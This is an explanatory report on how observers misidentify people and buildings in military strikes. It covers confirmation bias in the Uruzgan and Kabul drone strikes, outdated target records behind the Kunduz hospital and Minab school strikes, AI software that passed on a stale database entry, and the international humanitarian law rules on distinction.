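Neither result rules out the kind of learning Graybeal and colleagues worried about. Dyer and O'Kane used the same pictures before and after training, and their tests at new distances and times of day drew on the same image library. Those tests show that the soldiers could cope with some change in a vehicle's appearance, but not how well they would identify the vehicle in unfamiliar terrain.

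The method of training also matters. In the second experiment, some soldiers worked at their own pace, and after each mistake the program showed them the vehicle they had named next to the one on the screen. Others answered against the clock and learned only whether they were right. On types of images they had not practised with, the first group scored 88% and the second 79%. *Object Identification Errors Can be Predicted from Attention Biases Acquired During Training* compares two ways of learning line drawings of tanks. People who guessed each name and then got a correction made fewer errors than people who only watched the pictures and names. Afterwards the participants sorted the drawings into groups, and for those who had learned by guessing, the groupings predicted about half of their confusions. A trainer could use such a test to find which vehicles a soldier is likely to mix up.

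In Dyer and O'Kane's experiments, the soldiers who scored lowest before training still tended to score lowest after it, and some vehicles remained hard to tell apart when seen from certain angles.

All of this evidence is about vehicles, so we can infer little from it about how well observers judge people. Every picture in Dyer and O'Kane's tests showed one of 14 military vehicles, and soldiers had to choose from the names of those 14. They never had to decide whether a truck belonged to a farmer. Observers can learn to recognize a T-72 by its hot parts, which are in the same place on every T-72, but they can't tell a fighter from a farmer this way because both give off heat in the same way.

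## How expectation and crew talk turn an ambiguous image into a threat

A thermal camera cannot show whose side a person is on, so the people at the screen rely on other information, and much of it reaches them before the picture does. They may have an intercepted radio message, a description of a car, or a colleague's remark that this is a bad area in mind when they judge a few blurred shapes. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to read unclear evidence as fitting it. Military investigators have named this bias, or described something very like it, in several attacks that killed civilians.

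### From a report to a target

The error tends to build up in four steps.

1. A report names a threat. Fighters are gathering nearby, or a bomber will use a white car.
2. The crew reads unclear details in the light of that report. Something long becomes a rifle, and people walking quickly become people manoeuvring.
3. Each person passes the reading on, and the doubt drops out on the way. A man who might be holding something reaches the commander as an armed man.
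4. Somebody disagrees, but the objection arrives late or in weaker words, or never reaches anyone who can act on it.

As a crew comes to expect a threat, it needs less evidence to report one, even though the image has not changed. A crew expecting an ambush may call any long object a rifle, while one expecting farmers may first want to see a barrel and a stock.

A lower threshold can be justified when a reliable report says that fighters are unusually common on the road that night, but people make a mistake when they count the same report twice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intercepted message makes a commander think there is a 50% chance that a truck carries fighters. The crew sees a man holding a long object that farmers carry as often as fighters do, so the sighting should not change the estimate. But the crew has also heard the message, and calls the object a rifle. The commander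 treats this call as new evidence, and assumes the crew would be four times as likely to make it if the truck carried fighters as if it carried farmers. His estimate rises to 80%, and then to 94% after a second call of the same kind, although nobody has learned anything about the truck since the message came in.

A belief is also hard to correct if people count missing evidence in its favour. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), a study of the US military's own assessments of civilian deaths, describes a September 2015 airstrike on two homes in Mosul, Iraq, that killed four civilians. Targeting staff thought they were looking at an Islamic State headquarters, partly because up to seven men stood outside and some of them opened and closed a gate for arriving vehicles. Nobody saw a weapon. The military's reviewers wrote that this would not have seemed unusual, because Islamic State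 fighters avoided showing their weapons. But by the rules of probability, not seeing a weapon must weaken the case at least slightly if seeing one would have strengthened it.

The results of an attack can seem to confirm the belief that led to it. In November 2016, a special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, in Syria. It saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of home-made bombs. It hit a truck leaving the compound, saw what looked like secondary explosions, and used these to get approval to hit three buildings. Reviewers later found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions. The truck had been close to a building, which reflected the blast. The reviewers concluded that the factory was more likely a cotton gin and that the strike had killed two civilians. The task force still maintained that the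 gin was a lawful target, because Islamic State earned money from cotton.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

A US Special Forces team landed before dawn with about 50 Afghan police and soldiers near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. They had come to search for a bomb factory but could not start until 06:15. While they waited, they picked up radio messages calling Taliban fighters together for an attack. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the night's events for the Army and assembled a file of more than 2,000 pages. The geographer Derek Gregory uses that file to reconstruct the night in a long essay, which begins with *Under Afghan Skies (1)* from Geographical Imaginations.

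At 04:54, a gunship crew found three vehicles heading south, five or six kilometres from the nearest troops. The team's air controller, who relayed messages between the ground commander and the aircraft, answered at once that the vehicles were bad, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). He added that they still needed enough evidence to attack. The radio messages were about fighters gathering, and the controller himself connected those messages to the vehicles. From the picture, he could tell only that the vehicles were driving roughly towards Khod.

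The gunship's infrared camera could not show whether women or children were aboard, so its commander asked the crew of a Predator drone to check. The crew was at an Air Force base in Nevada, and the analysts watching the drone's video were in Florida. The table lists the sightings that followed, and the later ones come from Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

| Time | On the screen | What people called it |
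|---|---|---|
| 05:09 | People in the open beside a vehicle | "Definite tactical movement" (pilot) |
| 05:13 | People carrying objects | "Possible mortars" (sensor operator, to the crew); objects they could not identify (pilot, by radio) |
| 05:34 | A man getting into the back of a pickup | A man with a possible rifle (analysts and crew) |
| 05:36 to 05:38 | One small figure by an SUV, then two | Children (analysts); maybe a teenager (sensor operator); "possible children" (pilot, by radio) |
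| 05:41 | Some kind of scuffle in the back of the pickup | Potential use of human shields (pilot, by radio) |
| 06:17 | People stopping to pray at dawn | Something the Taliban do (sensor operator) |

The pilot later told McHale that by tactical movement he meant movement that was not random, as he expected normal civilians' movement to be. By that definition, people loading a car are also moving tactically. When the sensor operator noticed a cold spot on each passenger's chest, the pilot said the passengers were wrapping things up in their clothes to prevent identification. Like the reviewers in Mosul, he interpreted the lack of a visible weapon as concealment.

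At 05:36, two minutes after the first call of a possible rifle, the headquarters log recorded that the ground commander, citing the drone's video, had reported a positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. Some time after 05:40, he asked for more aircraft as a precaution. By the time his request reached the helicopter base, it had become an emergency call from troops in contact with the enemy, and the crews took off believing a fight was under way.

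The analysts' objection did reach the controller, but in a weaker form. They had reported "at least one child" without qualification, and the crew did not believe them. The sensor operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to call children and slow to call rifles. The pilot told McHale that when analysts called something and his crew was unsure, he passed it on as "possible". The controller therefore heard of a possible rifle and two possible children in one sentence, and could not tell that the analysts had been definite about the children but tentative about the rifle. The lead analyst, a contractor, told investigators that she had to be completely sure before she made an assessment. If she applied that rule to the children, her call deserved more weight than the crew gave it.

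Two Army helicopters eventually attacked the vehicles. Everyone in them was a civilian. They were shopkeepers, students, patients, families visiting relatives and men hoping to find work in Iran. Most were Hazaras, a group the Taliban had long persecuted. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

McHale put much of the blame on the drone crew. He wrote that they had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was something other than an attacking force, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. He also found that their reports led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). One of his investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript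 that suggested the crew wanted to confirm the target, and 13 in which they altered the analysts' assessments to match.

The crew's squadron commander replied that the arguments had stayed on the intercom and never affected what the pilot said by radio. He also pointed out that the controller was already pressing for an attack when the drone arrived. The transcript partly supports him. At 05:12 the controller had said that they needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone associated with them, and the pilot's radio message about the objects was more careful than the talk of mortars in the cabin. But the crew radioed "possible children", and the pilot also reported human shields by radio without consulting the analysts. In its statement, the US Air Force (2010) attributed the failings to both ground and air units.

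Outsiders can check what people said that night, but they still have to rely on testimony to judge how ambiguous the images were. The Pentagon has not released the drone's video, and the public file contains neither a full chat log nor an interview with the sensor operator.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, intelligence reports warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would attack Kabul airport with a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. On 29 August, three days after a deadly attack on the airport, drone crews saw a white Corolla drive to a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K. They followed it for about eight hours before an American drone fired on it in the courtyard of the driver's home. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who had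 worked for an aid organisation since 2006.

The military released 66 partly blacked-out pages of its investigation in January 2023, after the *New York Times* sued for them. In *Above the law*, Krebs (2023) uses them to trace how analysts interpreted each of Ahmadi's actions.

| On the screen | What analysts called it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A car making many stops around the city | Evasive driving, as before earlier ISIS-K attacks | An aid worker's day at work |
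| Men carefully loading heavy containers | Explosives | Water |
| A gate closing behind the car, and people moving in the courtyard | A likely staging point, and members of the plot | Ahmadi coming home to his family |

The description of the car was weak evidence. If a thousand white Corollas were on the road that morning and one carried a bomb, the description alone would give each car a one in a thousand chance of being the right one. The visit to the compound was stronger evidence, if the military was right about the compound. Almost everything after that fitted an innocent driver about as well as a bomber, because aid workers also make stops, pick up colleagues and lift heavy things with care. Eight hours of such observations should have barely changed the analysts' estimate. Instead, they became more confident, and when they saw a motorcycle nearby, they took it to match the original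 report.

Nobody at the screens seems to have objected as the analysts did over Uruzgan, but some information did weigh against the strike. After a commander had approved it, a new intelligence report said that the attackers would wait until the next day. The people watching went ahead because they did not want to lose sight of the car. Trees and an overhanging roof hid part of the courtyard. One analyst finally saw more movement coming from the house, but too late to react.

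Senior officers at first called the strike righteous, and the military admitted the error only after the *New York Times* published its own investigation. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then reviewed the case and found no violation of the law. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 1 April 2024

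Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the aid organisation World Central Kitchen, one after another, on a road in central Gaza at night, killing seven of its workers. The organisation had agreed the convoy's movements with the Israeli military.

The military published its account four days later. Its drone operators had seen a man they took for a gunman on one of the aid trucks the cars were accompanying, and then a second. The trucks unloaded at a warehouse and the cars drove on. A commander assumed the gunmen were now in the cars. An operator mistook a passenger's bag for a gun. According to the military, those who carried out the attack did not recognise the cars as World Central Kitchen's. The military called the strikes a serious violation of its own procedures, dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. World Central Kitchen replied that the military could not credibly investigate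 its own failure, and demanded an independent commission.

According to the military, its own video was enough to create the expectation, without any outside report. But the operators had seen the supposed gunmen on a truck, and they needed to know who was in the cars. Only someone who already expected a gun could take a bag on a passenger's shoulder as evidence of that.

### Krebs on what video does to a decision

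Krebs, a law professor in Australia, argues that aerial video burdens military decisions as well as informing them, though she does not claim that commanders would decide better without it. She says viewers notice what a camera shows and overlook what it leaves out, then fill the gaps with what they expect and forget that they have done so. Aerial video also hides most of the details that distinguish individuals, which makes it easier to fit people into a category such as "insurgent".

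One of her cases is an Israeli attack on a beach in Gaza on 16 July 2014. The military had intelligence that Hamas fighters would gather at a compound in the harbour. Drone operators saw several figures run into the compound, identified them as fighters, and fired twice. The missiles killed four boys aged ten and eleven and injured four other children. An intelligence officer testified that children and men run differently and that he'd felt these were adults. The only sign of adulthood the state mentioned was the figures' swift movement. After the first missile, the operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they worried about hitting civilians beyond it. Apparently nobody answered, and the second missile killed three boys on the public beach. Israeli authorities closed the case without charges. They accepted that observers on the ground could easily see these were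 children, but held that the attack's legality depended on what the person approving it could see from the air.

In another of her cases, Israeli forces shelled a house in Gaza in January 2009 and killed 21 members of the Al-Samouni family. The military said that staff in the war room had seen men carrying long objects in a grainy drone image and mistaken the objects for rocket-propelled grenades. The men were fetching firewood. Soldiers had ordered about 100 members of the family into that house the day before, and the ground battalion could have told the war room this. A United Nations mission concluded that the attack was deliberate, but its chairman, Richard Goldstone, later accepted the military's explanation.

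Krebs thinks the video crowded out the information from the ground, and she cites experiments by others with similar results. In a simulated emergency command post, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods gave people live aerial imagery along with spoken and written messages. Nearly all missed important changes that appeared only in the messages. Oron-Gilad and Parmet gave some soldiers on patrol a video feed from a robot vehicle a few dozen metres ahead. Those soldiers were slower to get their bearings and respond to threats than soldiers without the feed, and they reported a heavier workload.

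These experiments support her claim about attention better than her cases support her claims about particular biases. She suggests that confirmation bias, anchoring (adjusting too little from a first estimate) and availability (overrating whatever comes easily to mind) may all have played a part in Kabul. Any one of them would have led a crew to much the same judgments, so we can't tell from the files which were involved. An experiment could help distinguish them by showing the same video to two groups of trained analysts and telling only one group about a white Corolla.

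### How often it happens

The best public counts come from records that Khan, a journalist, obtained by suing the Pentagon. Hathaway and Khan draw on more than 1,300 assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military accepted a little over 200 of these reports as credible, meaning it thought there had more likely than not been civilian casualties. *New York Times* reporters also visited the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen others.

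| Factor | In the cases the military accepted | At the sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Staff took civilians for combatants | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents |
| Staff failed to detect civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of accepted cases, nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Explosives at the target went off | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
| A civilian walked in after release of the weapon | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure |

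One strike can involve several factors, so the rows overlap. Four per cent of a little over 200 cases is only eight or nine. But Hathaway and Khan also report that misidentification accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries, though they don't make clear which set of incidents they mean. So when crews mistake civilians for combatants, they may kill more people than in the average case.

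The gap between 4% and 17% may partly reflect differences in evidence. Military assessors relied heavily on video, often the same video that had misled the crew, while reporters could talk to survivors. In Ramadi in November 2015, staff watched someone drag what they recorded as an "unknown heavy object" into a building. They saw only on review that it was a small person, probably a child. Children appear among the casualties in 27% of the incidents the military accepted and in 62% of those that reporters examined on the ground. The gap may also exist because the sites reporters visited were not a random sample, or because reporters classified causes differently from the assessors.

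Neither column gives an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how often crews correctly identified people as combatants, and correct identifications aren't investigated. Eight misidentifications in 100 attacks would be far worse than eight in 50,000. Errors can also go unrecorded. The military rejected about 1,100 of the reports, and reporters found that civilians had died in some of those cases.

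The missing records also limit what anyone can conclude about crew talk. The Uruzgan crew sounded eager and dismissed contrary evidence, but other crews may have sounded the same when the people in the trucks really were fighters. If so, their talk would be a poor guide to whether they were right. Krebs acknowledges that a study of errors overlooks how successful decisions come about. To find out whether such talk predicts mistakes, someone with access to the archive would have to compare transcripts from cases where crews were right and cases where they were wrong, without knowing which were which.

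### Whether the errors were reasonable

Officers usually reply that such errors were reasonable given the danger and the lack of time. Krebs quotes the military's Kabul file, which describes the mistakes as "unavoidable given the circumstances". One analyst recalled that the risk of failing to stop an attack had weighed heavily. Investigators who know the outcome can easily be unfair to people who did not, and a member of McHale's team admitted to watching the film "from the end back". The ground commander in Uruzgan also faced real danger. His team had been ambushed on an earlier mission, and five men were wounded. At 05:34 the gunship protecting him ran low on fuel and left.

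The timelines don't support the claim about time, however. In Uruzgan, an hour and a half after the gunship first found the vehicles, they were six or seven kilometres from the nearest troops, no closer than at the start. McHale praised the ground commander's decision to wait. The commander's headquarters had legal advisers on call, but nobody contacted them all night. Three senior officers there were asleep, and the inexperienced captain on duty saw no need to wake them. In Kabul, staff were under real time pressure for the last few minutes, once the car had parked. For most of the eight hours before that, they could have tried to identify the driver or check the licence plate. Krebs found no sign in the file that anyone had tried either.

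In both cases the extra time made things worse, because the people watching used it to collect more sightings of the same kind. Even if the convoy or the driver was innocent, none of the new sightings could have shown it.

Two cases cannot show that most errors were unreasonable. Both were long watches, whereas a pilot supporting soldiers under fire may have only seconds to decide. A stronger version of the military's argument is that each person acted reasonably on what the others had told them. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan had every reason to believe that soldiers were in a fight, and a ground commander who hears of a positive identification will assume that somebody has made one. On this view, the group combined its information badly, and no individual need have been reckless. But a fault of that kind will recur until somebody changes the procedure, so it is hard to call the results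 unavoidable. After the strike on the cotton gin, the reviewers recommended against a full investigation because they did not expect it to produce any lessons.

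## When the picture is clear but the place or the date is wrong

The crews over Uruzgan and Kabul misjudged people they could barely make out. In other attacks, the attackers see a building clearly and hit what they aim at, but it turns out to be a hospital or a school. Either they have picked the wrong building, or they have the right one but its use has changed since someone listed it. A sharper camera doesn't correct either error. The attackers have to check that the building is the intended one and that the record of its use is still accurate.

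### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

Shortly after two in the morning, an American AC-130 gunship began firing on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and continued for about half an hour. The attack killed 42 staff and patients and injured dozens more, according to Hathaway and Khan. The hospital was on the no-strike list. The crew had meant to hit an Afghan intelligence service building that the Taliban had occupied when they took the city a few days earlier.

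US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. Over Kunduz they dodged a missile and moved further out than usual. From there, the coordinates of the intelligence building pointed their sensors at an open field. The crew looked nearby for a building that matched the Afghan forces' description and chose a large one, which was the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the same coordinates pointed the sensors at the correct building, but the crew stayed with the one that matched the description. About a minute before firing, they sent headquarters the coordinates of their target. Headquarters had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched those of the hospital on it.

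| What happened | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| The crew left without the no-strike list | Headquarters reads out the protected places near the target before the crew may fire |
| The coordinates led to an open field | The crew reports the mismatch and waits for someone to confirm the coordinates |
| The crew chose a building from a description | The crew asks for a detail that would rule out other large buildings nearby |
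| The coordinates later led to a different building | The crew treats two candidate buildings as a failed identification |
| Headquarters received the hospital's coordinates | Headquarters compares them with the no-strike list before the crew fires |

The first error was harmless, since nobody would attack an empty field. The danger came when the crew resolved the mismatch themselves. They had picked the hospital because it fitted the description, so the fit could not also confirm their choice. They had seen no hostile activity there.

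The final check in the table did not depend on the picture. A minute gives an officer little time to search a printed list, but a computer can compare one position with thousands of others almost instantly. MSF called the American headquarters at Bagram 12 minutes into the attack, and the staff there took another 17 minutes to realise what was happening. By then the gunship had stopped firing. The military disciplined 16 people and called the attack a "tragic accident". It concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Hathaway and Khan say commentators widely criticised that decision.

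### Minab, 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on a Saturday morning, which was a school day. That morning, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school building was on the attackers' target list.

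The school stood beside a compound belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of it. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) uses satellite images to trace the separation. On 20 October 2013, a single guarded wall surrounded the whole site. By 28 October 2016, new walls separated two buildings in the north-east corner from the rest of the compound, that corner had three gates of its own, and two raised guard posts were gone. Images from 2017 and 2018 show painted walls and grounds like those of other schools in the area. A teachers' representative told Amnesty that the building had been the compound's headquarters before it became a school, but Amnesty could not establish when the change happened.

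The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the missile had been aimed at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). That fits American officials' statements to reporters that the military still had the school on file as an IRGC facility. The school was also about 74 metres from the nearest building hit inside the compound, which makes it less likely that a missile aimed at the base went astray.

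Sources disagree about the number of dead. Iranian authorities first announced 168 deaths, a figure Amnesty could not corroborate. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* still gives that figure, alongside the Minab prosecutor's later count of 156. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, breaks the prosecutor's count down into 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155. He also cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* gives at least 175. The later counts of children are similar, so the sources disagree mostly about how many adults died.

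### The note and the database

An American analyst had noticed and recorded changes at the site by 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting, the analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but none of them updated its record.

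That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in information. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, is responsible for it and is building an automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the changeover is years late. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

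Repeated reviews add little protection when everyone consults the same record. As an invented example, suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching an outdated entry. If four reviewers each work from different evidence, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If they all rely on the same old entry and the same old photograph, and the first reviewer misses the error, the others probably will too, so the chance that all four miss it stays close to 50%.

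Optional vetting by the intelligence agencies might have broken this pattern. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. Vetting would have helped only if the agencies had looked beyond MIDB, at the analyst's note or a recent picture.

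### How old was the picture?

The *New York Times* reported that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, those images did not show the school. But Amnesty's images show the dividing wall in place by 2016 and the painted grounds by 2018, so an image taken seven years before the strike, in early 2019, should have shown both.

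The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the wall and the playground without anyone realising that they belonged to a school. A new photograph might have saved the school if the imagery was too old, but analysts who missed the evidence once could have missed it again. Albergotti's sources, mostly former officials, blame both problems. They say American staff failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite imagery, and that reviewers who don't compare new images with old ones have little reason to doubt a target.

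The Pentagon has not released its investigation, which could settle this. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. President Trump had suggested in March that Iran or someone else was responsible. In June he told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, and in July he said that people might never be able to say what had happened. CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

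On 17 September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, while a senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians. Amnesty also criticised Iran for putting a school next to a military compound.

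Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the American investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon considers the investigation finished.

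### The dispute over AI

Many people blamed software within days. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target, and if so whether a person had verified it, according to Military Times. Six days later, Albergotti's sources attributed the mistake to people. They said the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built up over decades, and that the analysts had missed both the changes in the images and public information about the school. A Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge of the strike took a similar view, telling Military Times he thought the missile had simply gone to the coordinates it was given.

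In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven staff did much of the work in minutes. They were under orders for an attack that hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent information, and the officials could not explain why they expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

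The two accounts are compatible. People classified the building as military years before the war, and software then recommended it as a target for the first day. Whether that means software "identified" the school depends on what the members of Congress meant by the word. How well Maven recognises objects in images hardly matters here, because the label came from a database. Reports differ on what the language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, Military Times that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, and Albergotti that it summarised documents. None of them reports that Claude singled out the school.

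According to the later account, AI was part of the process and passed the error on, because it had the same outdated record as everyone else. That makes it hard to accept without qualification Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make this error. The claim is more plausible for software that compares images or searches public sources. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many it misses.

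### Comparing two dates

Change detection compares images of the same place from different dates. Software first lines the images up so that each pixel covers the same piece of ground in both. It then corrects for differences in brightness and marks for an analyst any areas that still differ by more than a set threshold. Shadows, seasonal vegetation, parked vehicles and a different camera angle can all produce false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also means missing more real changes.

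A new wall is easier to find than its thickness suggests because it casts a shadow. In an image with half-metre pixels, a wall 30 cm thick is less than one pixel across. But if it is three metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, its shadow is three metres long, or six pixels. Along a wall 50 metres long, the shadow forms a straight-edged strip of about 600 changed pixels, which few natural changes resemble.

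The choice of image dates matters as much as the software. If staff had compared an image from 2019 with one from February 2026, the dividing wall would have appeared in both, and the software would not have marked it. They needed an older image from before 2016, when the site was still a single compound. In general, the older image should date from when somebody last confirmed what the building was for. A database can supply that date only if it records when an analyst last examined the building, not just when someone last edited the entry.

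Albergotti's sources say that reviewers commonly request a computer comparison when they notice an anomaly in their last look at a target before a strike. Nobody has said whether a reviewer requested one for Minab. A reviewer who has only an old photograph is unlikely to notice an anomaly, and so is unlikely to request a comparison when it would be most useful.

Running the comparison on every fixed target would avoid this but produce many false alarms. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings, and the software flags nine of those ten along with 300 of the other 990, since military bases change too. Checking all 309 sites at ten minutes each would take ten analysts a little over five hours, so they could finish in the time available. But only about 3% of the flagged sites would be civilian buildings, and people miss more of what they are looking for when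 it is rare.

### What a picture cannot establish

A comparison shows that something has changed on the ground, but someone still has to work out why. Each of the changes at Minab had a possible military explanation.

| Visible change | Date of the images | Possible military explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New dividing walls and separate gates | By October 2016 | The IRGC is dividing its base into zones |
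| Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | 2017 and 2018 | A recreation area for military families |
| People outside the entrances on school days | 2023 to 2025 | Staff arriving for work |

The first explanation was plausible. The IRGC had also walled off a clinic inside the same compound, and by December 2025 it had added walls, gates and probable guard positions elsewhere on the base. Software would have marked those changes as well as the ones at the school. The play markings are much harder to explain away, and an analyst who considered all three together should at least have suspected a school.

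Public records could have confirmed that the building was a school. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media. Albergotti reports that it also appeared in Iranian business listings. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and pass any conflict to a person. Listings can also be out of date, or false, since an enemy could register a barracks as a school. So when a map and the database conflict, someone still has to investigate which is right.

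A building's use can change without leaving any trace in a satellite image. If officers move out and a clinic moves in, images taken ten years apart may look almost identical. Someone who knows the town could tell analysts about the clinic, but that information would protect the patients only if it reached the database that planners use.

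## Why recognising an object does not settle whether it may be attacked

At Minab, the attackers had a clear view of a building but an outdated record of what it was for. A similar problem arises with people, and a better camera doesn't solve it. If a drone flies close enough for its crew to be certain that a man standing at a road junction has an AK-47 on his shoulder, they still don't know whether they may lawfully shoot him.

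### Four judgements about one man with a rifle

Getting from that picture to a lawful attack takes four separate judgements.

1. What the object is. It could be a rifle or a shovel. This depends mostly on how many pixels cover it, so a better sensor helps a great deal.
2. What the man is doing. He may be waiting, aiming, walking away or putting the rifle down. A still image rarely shows this, and even video may leave out whatever he is aiming at.
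3. What role he has. A uniform can show it. Otherwise the evidence lies mostly outside the picture, with informants, intercepted calls or people who know him.
4. Whether the law allows an attack on him now. This depends on the other three judgements, and the answer can change within seconds.

| Who he may be | What the camera shows | May the other side attack him? |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier | Rifle, uniform | Yes, unless he is out of the fight |
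| Member of an armed group | Rifle, ordinary clothes | Yes while he is fighting; between fights, lawyers disagree |
| Guard at a grain store | Rifle, ordinary clothes | No, unless he joins the fighting |
| Policeman | Rifle, perhaps a uniform | Usually not, unless the police belong to the armed forces or he joins the fighting |
| Herder | Rifle, perhaps animals nearby | No, unless he joins the fighting |
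| Soldier giving himself up | Rifle on the ground, hands raised | No |

In a thermal image, the group member, the guard, the policeman and the herder could look the same. Suppose 20 men carrying rifles pass the junction in a day and six of them are fighters. Even if software correctly identified all 20 rifles, a crew that treated everyone carrying one as a target would be wrong about 14 of the men.

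The crew doesn't always need all four judgements. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target because of his status, even when he is asleep, so what he is doing hardly matters unless he is surrendering or incapacitated. A civilian who fires at troops is a lawful target because of his conduct, so the crew needn't find out what he does for a living. The man at the junction is harder to judge because the crew can't see any status or conduct that would make him a lawful target. In Kabul in 2021, analysts correctly identified a car and men loading containers but misjudged the driver's role.

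Recognising an object comes closest to settling whether it may be attacked when the object is purely military equipment. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that when armies fight to destroy each other's tanks and aircraft, finding a lawful target is often a matter of recognising an object. Even then, the attackers have to consider any civilians nearby, and a tank's crew may be climbing out to surrender.

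### The rules

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

- Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction. The parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against the military ones.
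- Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for places that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. It also limits attacks on objects to those that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time.
- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities.
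- Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat. That means a person who is in the enemy's power, who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend himself. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.
- Article 57 obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

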